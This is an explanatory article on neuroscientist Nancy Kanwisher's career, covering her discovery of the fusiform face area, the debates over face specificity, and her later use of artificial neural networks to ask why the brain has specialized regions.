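# Nancy Kanwisher: her career, the fusiform face area and her turn to neural network models

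## Who is Nancy Kanwisher, and what has her career been?

Nancy Kanwisher is an American cognitive neuroscientist. She holds the Walter A. Rosenblith professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and is an investigator at its McGovern Institute for Brain Research. Her best-known discovery is the fusiform face area, a small region on the underside of the brain, usually larger on the right, that responds selectively to faces. Her department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, also credits her laboratory with helping to identify regions for places, bodies, written words, language, music and understanding other minds.

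Most of these findings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanning method that tracks changes in blood flow as an indirect sign of activity in different parts of the brain. They concern functional specialization, in which particular brain regions do particular mental jobs, such as recognising faces. Later in her career Kanwisher took up artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple units that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. She has also co-written work on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, initially to predict the next word or word fragment.

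Scientists have argued about functional specialization in the brain for two centuries. Kanwisher (2016), in *Functional Specificity in the Human Brain*, traces the debate to Franz Joseph Gall, who proposed that distinct mental faculties live in different parts of the brain and tried to read about 27 of them from the bumps on people's skulls. His opponent Jean Pierre Flourens cut out parts of pigeon and rabbit brains and concluded that all the faculties shared the same tissue. Paul Broca made Gall's idea respectable with a patient who, after damage to the left frontal lobe, could say only "tan". By 1990, neurologists had still mapped little more than speech, the basic sensory and motor areas, and a few large, fuzzy zones inferred from brain damage. Kanwisher wants to know which functions have their own region, because most do not, and says she does not much care where in the brain those regions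 are. In her experience, the most common result of an imaging experiment is that no region stands out.

### From biology to psychology

Kanwisher's first publication was about heart rates in diving birds. In the summer of 1979, while she was an MIT undergraduate, she and a visiting Norwegian student, Geir Wing Gabrielsen, raised cormorants and fitted them with heart-rate transmitters built by her father, a field biologist. The birds' hearts hardly slowed when they dived voluntarily. Physiologists had believed that a dramatic drop in heart rate was an adaptation to diving, but it turned out to be largely a fear response in birds held under water. The work appeared in *Science*, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Finding the place for faces* (2024).

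Kanwisher took her bachelor's degree in biology in 1980 but did not much enjoy the laboratory work. Her undergraduate research was on blood cells, and each experiment began with killing a mouse. In *From birds to brains*, her autobiographical essay for the Kavli Prize, she describes the psychology department as a refuge where researchers did not kill their subjects before studying them. There she worked for Molly Potter, a cognitive psychologist who later got her into graduate school from the bottom of the waiting list. Potter studied the mind through behaviour alone, drawing conclusions from how fast people respond and what mistakes they make. Kanwisher compares this to working out how a car runs by driving it around.

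Kanwisher also wanted to study the brain directly. In 1981, her first year as a graduate student, the cover of *Science* showed a blurry image of the human visual cortex at work. It was made with positron emission tomography (PET), an older scanning method that follows a radioactive tracer through the body. Kanwisher wrote a research proposal and sent it to all four of the world's brain imaging laboratories. She wanted to find out whether imagining a thing uses the same machinery as seeing it, whether attention changes the early stages of vision, and where the brain matches what the eyes take in against its stored knowledge of familiar objects. Potter was furious at first, because she saw the proposal as selling out to neuroscientists who did not understand what behavioural data could do, but she came round the next day. One laboratory replied, but nothing came of it.

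The behavioural experiments also went badly for years, and Kanwisher left graduate school three times to try journalism. In her "unofficial story" for Growing Up in Science's *Nancy Kanwisher* (2021), she recalls a summer internship at the Center for Investigative Reporting in San Francisco and a trip to Nicaragua at the height of the Contra war, where she faked a press pass and hitch-hiked in army jeeps. Potter took her back each time, insisting that her ideas were good and that she had been unlucky with the data.

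### Repetition blindness

Potter and her colleague Helene Intraub had noticed an oddity that rescued Kanwisher's doctorate. They had been showing people about seven pictures a second, a technique called rapid serial visual presentation, and asking which picture came up twice. Viewers felt they had seen most of the pictures and that none had repeated. Potter and Intraub let Kanwisher pursue the finding. Seventeen experiments and nine months later, she handed in her thesis on "repetition blindness", and MIT awarded her the PhD in 1986.

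In one test, people saw the sentence "When she spilled the ink there was ink all over" one word at a time and had to repeat it immediately, word for word. Kanwisher reported in 1990, in *Binding and Type-Token Problems in Human Vision*, that they most often said something like "When she spilled the ink there was all over." They dropped the second "ink" even though the sentence was then ungrammatical and didn't make sense. In other tests the blindness persisted when three words separated the two occurrences, and when one was in capitals and the other in lower case, so a simple clash of shapes on the screen cannot explain it.

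Kanwisher tested whether the first "ink" makes the second harder to recognise. When people had only to name the last word of a rapid list, an earlier appearance of the same word helped them, so the second occurrence does get recognised and the problem must arise afterwards. Her explanation distinguishes types from tokens. The word "ink" is a type, and each appearance of it on the screen is a token. In her account, the visual system identifies the type both times but fails to register the second appearance as a separate event. Repetition blindness therefore suggests that recognising something and noting that it has happened again are separate steps, even though they feel like one.

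The 1990 paper extended the result to colours and letters. In each version, sixteen Berkeley students saw four items for a fraction of a second and reported the two that small boxes had marked in advance. When they got the first colour right, they also got the second right 49% of the time if the two differed and 24% if they matched. For letters, the figures were 60% and 41%. The gap nearly disappeared when the boxes appeared only after the display. Kanwisher called this "a bit mysterious" and suspected that the longer exposures required by this harder task were the cause.

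The same paper contains an early comparison between human vision and neural networks, then usually called connectionist networks. These networks had trouble keeping track of which feature belonged to which object, so they could confuse a red X and a green O with a red O and a green X. They also had trouble representing two instances of the same thing. Kanwisher noted that people make both kinds of mistake, and suggested that the networks might therefore model some stages of vision better than symbol-manipulating programs, which make neither. But people don't miss a word because it follows its synonym, so she thought the resemblance might end somewhere before the brain retrieves meanings.

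Other psychologists have disputed where the effect arises. *Effects of Lexicality and Distinctiveness on Repetition Blindness* contrasts perceptual theories, including hers, with theories that place the failure in memory. The experiments in *Repetition Blindness, Forward and Backward* provided evidence against the idea that people merely fail to retrieve the repeated item from memory, but they showed losses for the first of two identical letters as well as the second. That paper proposes a modified version of Kanwisher's theory. Her split between types and tokens seems to have proved useful, though the details of the theory needed work.

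### Nuclear strategy, Berkeley and the way into a scanner

By the time her thesis succeeded, Kanwisher had already decided that she would not make it in science. She took a MacArthur Foundation Fellowship in Peace and International Security (not the foundation's "genius" grant) and studied nuclear strategy, for one year by her own account or two according to her MIT department's page. She looked for cognitive biases that sustained misconceptions about American foreign and military policy, but came to think that the economic forces behind arms production were a bigger cause of bad policy. From then on she kept science and politics apart, but she stayed politically active. Norwegian SciTech News mentions her part in launching a Harvard–MIT campaign for divestment from Israel in the early 2000s, a newspaper advertisement against attacking Iraq, and her support for MIT students who protested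 against the bombing of Gaza.

Kanwisher returned to research on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, working with the psychologist Anne Treisman at the University of California, Berkeley. Treisman had shown that people whose attention is elsewhere sometimes combine the features of different objects, confidently reporting a green T when the display held a blue T and a green O. Kanwisher saw this error as related to repetition blindness. In Treisman's error the visual system wrongly joins two features in a single object, while in repetition blindness it fails to attach one feature to two objects. The work led to a faculty job at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), when she had, by her recollection, two publications.

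Throughout this period she had been asking for time on a scanner. In her first semester at UCLA, she got a call from John Mazziotta, who had published the 1981 image and now ran the university's PET laboratory. He needed a psychologist as a consultant on a grant. She agreed and reminded him that nobody had yet done the experiments she had once pitched to him. After a year of back and forth, he needed a letter of collaboration from her that same afternoon, and she asked for two subjects in return. She used them for her first brain imaging experiment, about ten years after her proposal. She now thinks the delay may have helped her, because it gave her a decade to learn what the open questions about the mind were.

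By then fMRI was overtaking PET. It was much cheaper and used no ionising radiation, so a researcher could scan the same person as often as she liked. The Martinos Center at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston was the centre of the new field. Kanwisher moved from UCLA to Harvard to be near it, though by her account she was almost certain to get tenure at UCLA and almost certain not to get it at Harvard. Even then she waited more than a year to be offered scanner time, on Saturdays from six to nine in the morning. In a February 2026 interview for WBUR's *Brainwaves*, she likened the experience to being handed the keys of a 747 and told to fly to Europe. She had no grant and expected to lose the slot unless she found something quickly, and then she found the face area.

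The exact years Kanwisher spent at UCLA and Harvard are hard to establish. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences gives them as "several years each". She still had a Berkeley address in 1990, and by the spring of 1995 she was running scans as a junior member of the Harvard faculty. She returned to MIT as a professor in 1997, the year she published her work on the fusiform face area, and has stayed there. She was a founding member of the McGovern Institute, according to the institute's *Architecture of the Mind*, though some biographies wrongly call her its founder.

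### Teaching and mentoring

The spring 2019 version of Kanwisher's main undergraduate course, 9.13 The Human Brain, is free online. Its official page, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Human Brain* (2019), describes a survey of the mind's core abilities and how the brain carries them out. The main cases are face recognition, navigation, number, language, music and social cognition. The course puts unusual weight on what each technique in the field can and cannot show. Kanwisher assigns no textbook because she thinks any would soon be out of date. Students read about two research papers a week and design an experiment on intuitive physics, the everyday grasp of how objects behave. Most of the lectures are on video, but a few are missing, including one in which the neuroscientist Ann Graybiel leads the dissection of a human brain.

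The first lecture begins with a friend of Kanwisher's, Bob, who collapsed in her house one morning. For several years he had been getting lost, even in his home town, while doing well in a demanding job. Doctors eventually found a benign tumour the size of a lime in the middle of his brain, and surgeons removed it. The story introduces functional specialization well, because Bob had lost one ability while the rest of his mind worked normally. Kanwisher told WBUR that she, of all people, should have understood sooner. The video of the lecture has had more than 10 million views, a record for OpenCourseWare according to Norwegian SciTech News.

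For a lecture on neuroanatomy, Kanwisher had her head shaved in front of the class by a graduate student, Rosa Lafer-Sousa, who drew the brain's regions on her scalp, where hair would have obscured them. "It grows back. Who cares?" Kanwisher said afterwards. She also keeps a website of short lectures for newcomers, Nancy's Brain Talks, and gave a TED talk in 2014. She says she does all this because the public pays for the research and scientists owe something back, although she told MIT OpenCourseWare's podcast, Chalk Radio, that it is also fun.

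Several of the people Kanwisher trained now lead their fields. Rebecca Saxe, her doctoral student, discovered a brain region that responds when people consider what someone else is thinking. Josh McDermott, who helped with the first face scans as an undergraduate, studies hearing. Both are now her colleagues at MIT, as is Evelina Fedorenko, a former postdoctoral researcher of hers who works on language. Katharina Dobs, another alumna of the lab, now runs a group in Giessen, Germany, and her neural network experiments did much to change the direction of Kanwisher's own research. Kanwisher attributes her own survival in science to Potter's patience. She has supported postdoctoral researchers at MIT in turn, and in 2015 she won her department's award for outstanding mentorship.

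### Honours

The US National Academy of Sciences gave Kanwisher its Troland Research Award in 1999 and elected her a member in 2005, one of 72 people elected that year according to MIT News. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2009. In 2022 she received the National Academy's Award in the Neurosciences, a $25,000 prize awarded every three years, for what the citation called "pioneering research into the functional organization of the human brain" (McGovern Institute, 2022). Some biographies date that award to 2002, the year MIT gave her a MacVicar fellowship for her undergraduate teaching.

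Her largest honour is the 2024 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience. She shared the $1 million prize with Doris Tsao of the University of California, Berkeley, and Winrich Freiwald of Rockefeller University, who later found face-selective patches in macaque monkeys and recorded from the cells inside them. Freiwald had been a postdoctoral researcher under Kanwisher. The Kavli Prize's *2024 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience* honours the three for discovering "a highly localized and specialized system for representation of faces" in the cortex of humans and other primates. John O'Keefe, a Nobel laureate on the committee, said of the winners that "no one of them could have taken it as far". Kanwisher received the António Champalimaud Vision Award in 2025. In May 2026 the Vision Sciences Society's *2026 Ken Nakayama Medal for Excellence in Vision Science* recognised her brain imaging work, her mentoring and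 her more recent research with network models.

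## How did she find the fusiform face area, and has the claim held up?

Some brain injuries leave people unable to recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia, though they still know their friends by voice or from a description. Most patients have other visual problems too, because a typical injury is much larger than any one functional area, but a few seem to recognise objects perfectly well. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, describe the reverse in a patient, CK, who had severe trouble recognising objects but none with faces. CK had collected toy soldiers and could no longer tell them apart. If an injury can take away either ability and leave the other, the brain probably does not use the same tissue for both.

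These patients made faces a promising subject for Kanwisher when she finally got her Saturday-morning scanner slot. She first studied object perception but got only weak results. With the slot at risk, she tried faces. In her Kavli essay, she writes that a face circuit was the one thing that "almost had to be present in the brain". In the early 1990s, PET studies by other groups had shown activity in the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain, while people looked at faces. By 1996 an fMRI group had found parts of it that responded more to faces than to letter strings or textures. But none of these results showed that the response was specific to faces.

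### The 1997 experiment

Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun, a postdoctoral researcher from another laboratory, scanned 15 people as they viewed photographs of faces and of assorted common objects (*The Fusiform Face Area*, 1997). In 12 of the 15, a patch of the fusiform gyrus responded significantly more to the faces. About half the people had the patch only on the right side and the others had it on both sides, according to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*.

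A stronger response to faces than to objects could have several causes. Faces might simply hold people's attention better. The patch might respond to anything human or alive, or it might do its work whenever people have to tell similar things apart. The team therefore returned to the same patch in each person and ran new comparisons:

| Comparison | People tested | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
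| Two-tone faces against scrambled versions of them | 5 | A response to patches of light and dark |
| Front-view faces against houses | the same 5 | A response to any set of similar-looking things |
| Three-quarter-view faces, hair hidden, against hands | 5 others | A response to any part of a person |
| The same faces and hands, while watching for immediate repeats | the second 5 | Differences in attention |

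The patch responded more strongly to the faces every time. The repeat-spotting task is the most useful for judging whether attention explained the difference, because people had to look closely at the hands too.

Researchers usually give the size of an fMRI response as a percentage rise over the signal recorded while a person is just looking at a fixation point. Lecture notes from 2007 on MIT OpenCourseWare pool figures from several of the laboratory's studies. Front-view faces raised the signal by 1.9 to 2.3%, cartoon faces by 1.7%, hands by 0.7%, buildings by 0.6% and objects by 0.6 to 1.1%. The region responds much more strongly to faces, but it also responds to other things, and critics have based arguments on that.

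A separate group, McCarthy, Puce and colleagues, published a similar result the same year in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus* (1997). They used flowers as their comparison. Flowers shown among meaningless shapes activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides, but flowers shown among other objects did not. A smaller region, mostly on the right, responded specifically to faces.

### Half the data to find it, half to measure it

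No two brains fold exactly alike, so it was not obvious what counted as the same place in two people. Kanwisher's team taped printouts of each participant's brain activity along a wall and spent days walking up and down, looking for what they had in common. Nearly everyone had a face patch in roughly the same spot, low on the right side and just above the cerebellum.

The statistics were harder, because an fMRI scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the software tested each one separately. If a scan had 20,000 voxels and none of them responded differently to faces, about 1,000 would still pass the test by chance at the usual threshold of one in twenty. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence from each voxel as the number of tests goes up. Kanwisher thought it too strict, and she found the main alternative impossible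 to understand.

Kanwisher split each person's data in half. She used one half to pick out the voxels that responded more to faces than to objects, and treated them as that person's face area. She then measured how strongly those voxels responded in the other half, doing the calculations in Excel. She might have picked some voxels by luck, but that luck would not carry over to the second half, so chance was a poor explanation if the preference for faces showed up again. This method also left her one region to test instead of thousands of voxels.

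This is the functional region of interest method, and it also deals with the anatomical problem. If one volunteer's face area lies further forward than another's, averaging their brain scans would blur the two. Finding the region separately in each person lets researchers compare the same region across people and keep testing it with new pictures for years. Roger Tootell and his colleagues had used the method before Kanwisher to study a region that processes visual motion, and her group developed it further.

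In 2006 the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues argued that the extra "localizer" scans can be unnecessary, and that deciding in advance where to look can give a biased or narrow picture of the brain. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) replied in *Divide and Conquer* that science has to organise facts into general patterns and test hypotheses about them, and that regions defined by function help with this. Researchers can add to what they know about the fusiform face area only if they can find it again. But Friston has a point too, because anyone who measures only the face area will miss activity next to it, which turned out to matter in the dispute over expertise.

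### Evidence from people and monkeys

Over the next few years, Kanwisher's laboratory ran dozens of control experiments. Some used "Mooney" faces, stark black-and-white images that are hard to see as faces when they are upside down. The region responds almost twice as strongly to the upright versions, though the black and white areas are the same. In another experiment, Frank Tong and Kanwisher showed a face to one eye and a picture of something else to the other, which makes people see first one picture and then the other. The response rose when they saw the face, though nothing on the screen had changed. Kanwisher and Galit Yovel found that the region is sensitive to whose face is shown when the face is upright, but not when it is upside down. People's behaviour is similar, since turning a picture upside down harms their recognition of faces more than their recognition of objects.

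These experiments show when the region is active, but they don't show that people need it to recognize faces. Electrical stimulation provides stronger evidence of that. Kanwisher and Yovel cite two studies in which stimulating face-selective sites on the underside of the temporal lobe left patients briefly unable to identify faces. Kanwisher and others have since found that stimulating the region can make a person see a face that isn't there.

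Studies of infants and blind people suggest that the region does not depend on years of looking at faces. Heather Kosakowski, Rebecca Saxe, Kanwisher and others found it in six-month-olds, answering critics who had pointed out that nobody had found face-selective responses in infants. Plaza, Renier and colleagues taught people who had lost their sight early in life to recognise simple drawings of faces using a device that turns shapes into sound. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023) reports that the sounds of faces preferentially activated the left face area, which is usually smaller than the right. In 2020 Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues reported face-selective responses in the same part of the brain when people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces with their hands.

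A result from monkeys is hard to reconcile with the findings in blind people. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that macaques raised without ever seeing a face did not develop the usual face-selective patches. Blind people hear and touch others, so they have some experience of faces. Humans may not need to see faces for the region to develop, but the studies of blind people do not show that it can develop without any experience.

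Recordings from monkeys have also provided the most direct evidence of selectivity. A single voxel in a human scan averages over a huge number of cells, so a moderate response to objects could come from cells that respond a little to everything or from a mixture of cells that each respond to one kind of thing. Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues used fMRI to find face patches in two macaques, then used electrodes to record from 320 visually responsive cells in those patches as the animals looked at 96 images. Of these cells, 97% responded selectively to faces, and most responded to almost nothing else.

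The monkey results suggested that the human face area might look less selective than it is because fMRI blurs it with neighbouring regions. Kanwisher's group tested this with pictures of bodies, which had seemed to activate the area strongly. They shrank the voxels from 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres to 1.4 × 1.4 × 2, about a ninth of the volume. At that resolution they could see two adjacent regions, one selective for faces and the other for bodies.

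### Faces or expertise?

Isabel Gauthier, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, accepts that the region responds strongly to faces but disputes the reason. Tarr and Gauthier (2000) point out that people usually recognise a face as a particular person but a chair just as a chair, and have had far more practice with faces than with almost anything else. On this account, the region handles fine distinctions that practice has made automatic, so a keen birdwatcher should also use it to tell birds apart.

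Gauthier and her colleagues trained volunteers to tell apart "Greebles", a family of invented figures, and found that activity in the face area changed with training. They then scanned people who were already experts on cars or birds, and found that the right face area responded more strongly to cars in the car experts and to birds in the bird experts. Kanwisher had helped design this second study.

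Neither result persuaded her and Yovel. Greebles look somewhat like faces or bodies, so they are a poor test. Gauthier's team had also defined the "face area" as a square more than a centimetre across, which was bound to include some neighbouring tissue. Three later studies trained people for many hours on objects that looked like neither faces nor bodies. None found a significant increase in the face area, but all three found one nearby, in a region that responds to the shapes of objects in general.

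The car and bird results are harder to dismiss. Of the three follow-up studies Kanwisher and Yovel list, one replicated the effect, one found a marginal trend and one found no effect. Even where the effect appeared, faces produced at least twice the response that cars or birds did. Kanwisher and Yovel think experts pay more attention to the things they love. They note that a person's expertise was linked to the response when people judged where a picture was, but not when they had to tell one car or bird from another, which is when the link should have appeared if the region handles expertise.

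In 2012 Rankin McGugin, Gauthier and colleagues addressed the blurring objection by using high-resolution fMRI. They still found that the response to cars in the face area rose with people's skill at recognising cars. Within that part of the fusiform gyrus, the effect was limited to a small area around the peak of the response to faces. This counts against the idea that the effect spills over from neighbouring tissue, though attention could still play some part.

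Kanwisher returned to the question with neural networks in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis* (Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs, 2023). Networks trained to sort ordinary objects were a better starting point for learning expert distinctions than networks trained to recognise faces, so a brain learning to tell cars apart would do better to build on its object regions. However, brains do not necessarily do what works best. On the evidence so far, expertise can probably raise the fusiform face area's response somewhat, but it does not explain why faces produce so much more activity there than anything else.

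### Regions or patterns?

James Haxby objected that the brain represents faces and objects in overlapping patterns of activity spread over a wide area. In 2001, he and his colleagues could tell from the pattern across a broad stretch of visual cortex whether a person was looking at faces, cats, houses, shoes or other things. Even the patterns within patches that responded most to one category distinguished the others. If Haxby is right, the face area's weak response to a shoe is part of how the brain represents shoes.

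Kanwisher and Yovel replied that the face area contributes little to recognising anything other than faces. Two studies, one in humans and one in monkeys, found that the pattern within face-selective patches could not distinguish one kind of non-face object from another. Even if the information were there, the brain might not use it, since some people with prosopagnosia recognise objects normally. By 2005 Haxby and his colleagues had accepted that face regions are "not well suited to object classifications that do not involve faces". Haxby's broader point about overlapping patterns for ordinary objects still stands, because most of the cortex he measured lies outside the face area, and nothing Kanwisher found there rules out such patterns.

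Recent recordings from macaques suggest that face cells use both a general code and a special one, a fraction of a second apart. In a study from Tsao's laboratory, *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. They described each picture by 60 numbers taken from an object-recognition network. For each cell, they worked out which combination of those numbers best predicted its firing, which defines a direction in a 60-dimensional space. If a cell uses the same code for faces and other objects, the direction worked out from faces should match the one from objects.

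For about the first 100 milliseconds, the two directions roughly matched. The cells fired more for anything that looked more like a face, which is a good way to detect faces. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the code for faces changed across the whole population. In one face patch, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their preference along the main dimensions, and the cells became sensitive to finer features that help distinguish faces. Nothing like this happened when the monkeys saw other objects.

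The switch is strong evidence for machinery specific to faces, as Kanwisher has long argued. But the study also complicates the older view that these cells respond only to faces. Their responses to objects were predictable, and only about half the cells in each of the two patches met the study's threshold for face selectivity. That threshold differs from the one behind the 97% figure, so the numbers do not directly contradict each other. The monkeys had been looking at faces all their lives, so the experiment cannot show whether evolution or practice produced the switch.

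### How far does specialization go?

Researchers soon used the same method to find other specialized regions. In 1998 Russell Epstein and Kanwisher described the parahippocampal place area, which responds strongly to scenes, even empty rooms, and only weakly to single objects. In 2001 Paul Downing, Kanwisher and colleagues reported the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies and body parts. Another region responds to written words. It can hardly have evolved for reading, which is only a few thousand years old. In 2007 Chris Baker, Kanwisher and colleagues found that it responded more to Hebrew words in people who could read Hebrew than in people who could not. Experience can evidently produce a specialized region, though this doesn't settle whether the face area develops that way.

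But such regions are rare. In 2006 Downing, Kanwisher and colleagues scanned 12 people while they looked at scenes and 19 categories of object. They found the expected regions for faces, places and bodies, but no other strongly selective ones. A supposed region for tools did not respond significantly more to tools than to other non-animal categories, such as fruit and vegetables. In 2022 Meenakshi Khosla, Murty and Kanwisher analysed a large public set of scans without deciding beforehand which categories to look for. They found a population of cells that responds selectively to food, which the 2006 survey may have missed.

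Specialization extends beyond vision. Saxe and Kanwisher found that a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more to stories about a person's false belief than to stories about an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story describe something that misrepresents the world, but only the first involves a mind. In 2015 Sam Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott played 165 everyday sounds to ten people and looked for the main patterns of response in the auditory cortex. One pattern was selective for music and another for speech.

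Physical reasoning is a less clear case. In 2016 Jason Fischer, Kanwisher and colleagues showed people unstable towers of blocks and asked either which way they would fall or whether they had more blue or yellow blocks. Judging the fall produced more activity in a set of frontal and parietal regions than judging the colors did. In 2025 Vivian Paulun, Kanwisher and colleagues found that some parts of this network respond more to solid "things" and others to "stuff" that flows, such as liquids and sand. The shape-processing part of the visual cortex has a similar division. Game designers typically simulate a solid as a mesh and a liquid as a mass of particles, and the researchers suggest that the brain may do something similar.

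Fischer and his colleagues avoided calling these regions a dedicated physics module because they overlap with a network that helps with almost any difficult task. Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher had tested that network in 2013 with seven very different tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes were more active during the harder version of each task.

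## Why did she turn to neural networks to explain the brain?

Kanwisher learned from brain scans that people have special machinery for faces, but the scans couldn't explain why the brain doesn't handle everything with what she calls "generically powerful mush". She told WBUR that for years she ended every talk with this puzzle and never thought anyone would solve it. Researchers can't rebuild a person's visual system with different goals, or control what someone sees from birth, to find out whether a face area still appears, but they can do both with an artificial neural network.

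Kanwisher's 1990 paper compared human vision with the connectionist networks of the day, but she did not expect to take AI models seriously as hypotheses about the brain. "Many other people jumped on this bandwagon long before I did," she said. Around 2012, more computing power and more training examples abruptly made networks good at recognising objects in photographs, which gave neuroscientists a working model of object recognition to compare with the brain.

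### How a network learns to recognise pictures

Most of the networks in this work are convolutional neural networks. The input is a picture, stored as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers from one small patch by its connection strengths and adds up the results. The network uses the same sets of connection strengths across the whole picture, so it can detect an edge wherever it falls. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, and so on up to a final layer with one unit for each possible label, such as "dog" or "toaster".

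The connection strengths start out random, so the first answers are no better than chance. After each batch of labelled pictures, the training program calculates which small changes to the connections would reduce the error and makes them, so nobody has to specify which features the network should use.

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures. If pictures that produce similar activity in one layer of the network also produce similar activity in one brain area, the two represent the pictures similarly. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) reports that early layers resemble early stages of human vision and later layers resemble later stages, in both where and when the activity occurs. An untrained network also resembled the brain to some extent, but this ordering appeared only after training on real-world categories.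 Kanwisher finds these similarities astonishing, but adds that brains and networks are "not the same thing".

### Searching 3.45 million pictures for a counterexample

Researchers can use such a model to test the old claim that the fusiform face area is selective for faces, and the test can be much more demanding than one done with a scanner. The claim would be in serious doubt if a picture of something else excited the area more than any face did. By 2021 researchers had measured the area's response to hundreds of images, but nobody can scan people while they look at millions.

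In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues, including Kanwisher, built models to predict how the brain's face, place and body regions respond to images. They scanned four people for about ten hours each while they viewed 185 photographs, each at least 20 times. For each of 60 existing image-recognition models, the researchers found the weighted sum of the model's units that best reproduced a region's response to some of the photographs, then tested it on photographs they had left out.

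One of the best models was the network ResNet-50. For people whose scans had not been used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the real responses, where 1 would be perfect. Professors who had published extensively on these regions scored 0.77, and volunteers who rated how well each picture represented a face, a body or a place scored 0.64. The gap was much wider for pictures within a region's preferred category, such as faces for the face area. There the model scored 0.50, the professors 0.17 and the volunteers 0.03. Some faces excite the face area more than others, and the model captured some of that variation that the experts missed.

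The team then ran about 3.45 million photographs through the models and inspected the 5,000 with the highest predicted response for each region. All of them belonged to the expected category. When the team removed the dataset that consisted only of faces and repeated the search for the face area, the top 5,000 still all contained faces. They also used an image generator to create pictures meant to raise the predicted responses further, and these were recognisable as faces, bodies or places.

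This result might have been guaranteed, since the researchers had located the face area by its preference for faces. To check, they ran the same procedure on a group of units in AlexNet, an older network, that had also responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes or objects. For those units, 85% of the top pictures were not faces. So the procedure doesn't always pick out faces, and a unit can pass the usual check for face selectivity while responding most strongly to something else.

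The main weakness is that the millions of responses are predictions. The team would have scanned people looking at any non-face picture predicted to strongly excite the face area, but the search found none. If the model's prediction is too low for a picture that strongly excites the real face area, the search will miss it, and the researchers expect poor predictions for abstract images. The result makes a major exception among ordinary photographs unlikely, but it provides little evidence about drawings or symbols.

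### One network, two tasks

Katharina Dobs, then a postdoctoral researcher in Kanwisher's laboratory, addressed the "why" question directly with Martinez and other colleagues in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022). They first trained separate networks for faces and for objects. Each did poorly at the other's task, which suggests that the two tasks call for different features. They then trained a single network to identify both the person in each face picture and the category of each object. The training mixed the pictures together and gave no indication that faces were a separate kind of problem.

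The combined network became good at both tasks. To find out how, the researchers switched off some of its units and measured the effect on each task. Switching off the units that mattered most for faces hurt the network's performance on faces far more than on objects. Switching off the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. The early layers served both tasks, and the tasks separated in later layers. This pattern resembles the one in brain-injured patients, who can lose either ability and keep the other.

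Kanwisher told WBUR that the hair stood up on the back of her neck. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," she said in the MIT News article *An optimized solution for face recognition*. She concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because that is "what an optimized solution looks like".

A network might split any two tasks it had to learn. To test this, the researchers trained networks to recognise objects along with kinds of food or cars, for which the human brain did not seem to have special regions. These networks split their tasks less than the face network did, which made the result more convincing because the amount of separation seemed to match the pattern in the brain. But later that year, Khosla, Murty and Kanwisher found cells that respond selectively to food. The control still shows that faces produce an unusually clear split, but food is no longer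 an example of something the brain does not specialise in.

In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to behaviour. Networks trained to recognise faces showed many classic quirks of human face perception. These included the extra trouble people have with upside-down faces and the other-race effect, in which people find it harder to tell apart faces from a racial group they have seen less of. Networks trained only to categorise objects did not show the same quirks.

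### Does the network's reason have to be the brain's reason?

*Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) presents a general strategy for explaining why the brain has a particular feature. A researcher trains a network on a task and checks whether it develops a feature found in people. If it does, and networks trained on other tasks do not, the feature probably results from doing that task well. Evolution and experience have also made brains good at the task, so the brain may have the feature for the same reason.

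The comparison with other tasks is essential because if face selectivity appears whatever the training, the need to recognise people does not explain it. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found some face selectivity in networks with no training. They gave AlexNet random connection strengths and examined the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer. About 250 of them, or 0.6%, responded significantly more to faces than to other things. These units also responded more strongly to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and their selectivity held for new sets of face pictures.

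Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, got a different result with an untrained ResNet-50. Some units seemed to prefer faces, but the preference did not hold up on other standard sets of pictures. Their network and criteria differed from Baek's, so random wiring may still provide a weak initial preference. But even in Baek's networks, the units helped to detect that a face was present, which is much easier than recognising whose face it is.

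Object training is a stronger rival explanation. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), Zhao, Chen and colleagues took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the final layer to sort faces from objects. Turning the pictures upside down lowered accuracy on faces by 5 to 8 percentage points but did not lower accuracy on objects in any of the networks. The networks also classed 13 to 20% of face-like objects, such as food arranged to look like a face, as faces, compared with 5 to 7% of ordinary objects. In another experiment, the researchers retrained the final layer to recognise 1,000 people.

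They take this as evidence that face processing can grow out of general object recognition. But the retraining for the first test used 12,880 pictures of faces, so the finished networks already had experience with faces. Their results show that features learned from objects can be useful for processing faces, which is compatible with Dobs's claim that features learned from faces work much better.

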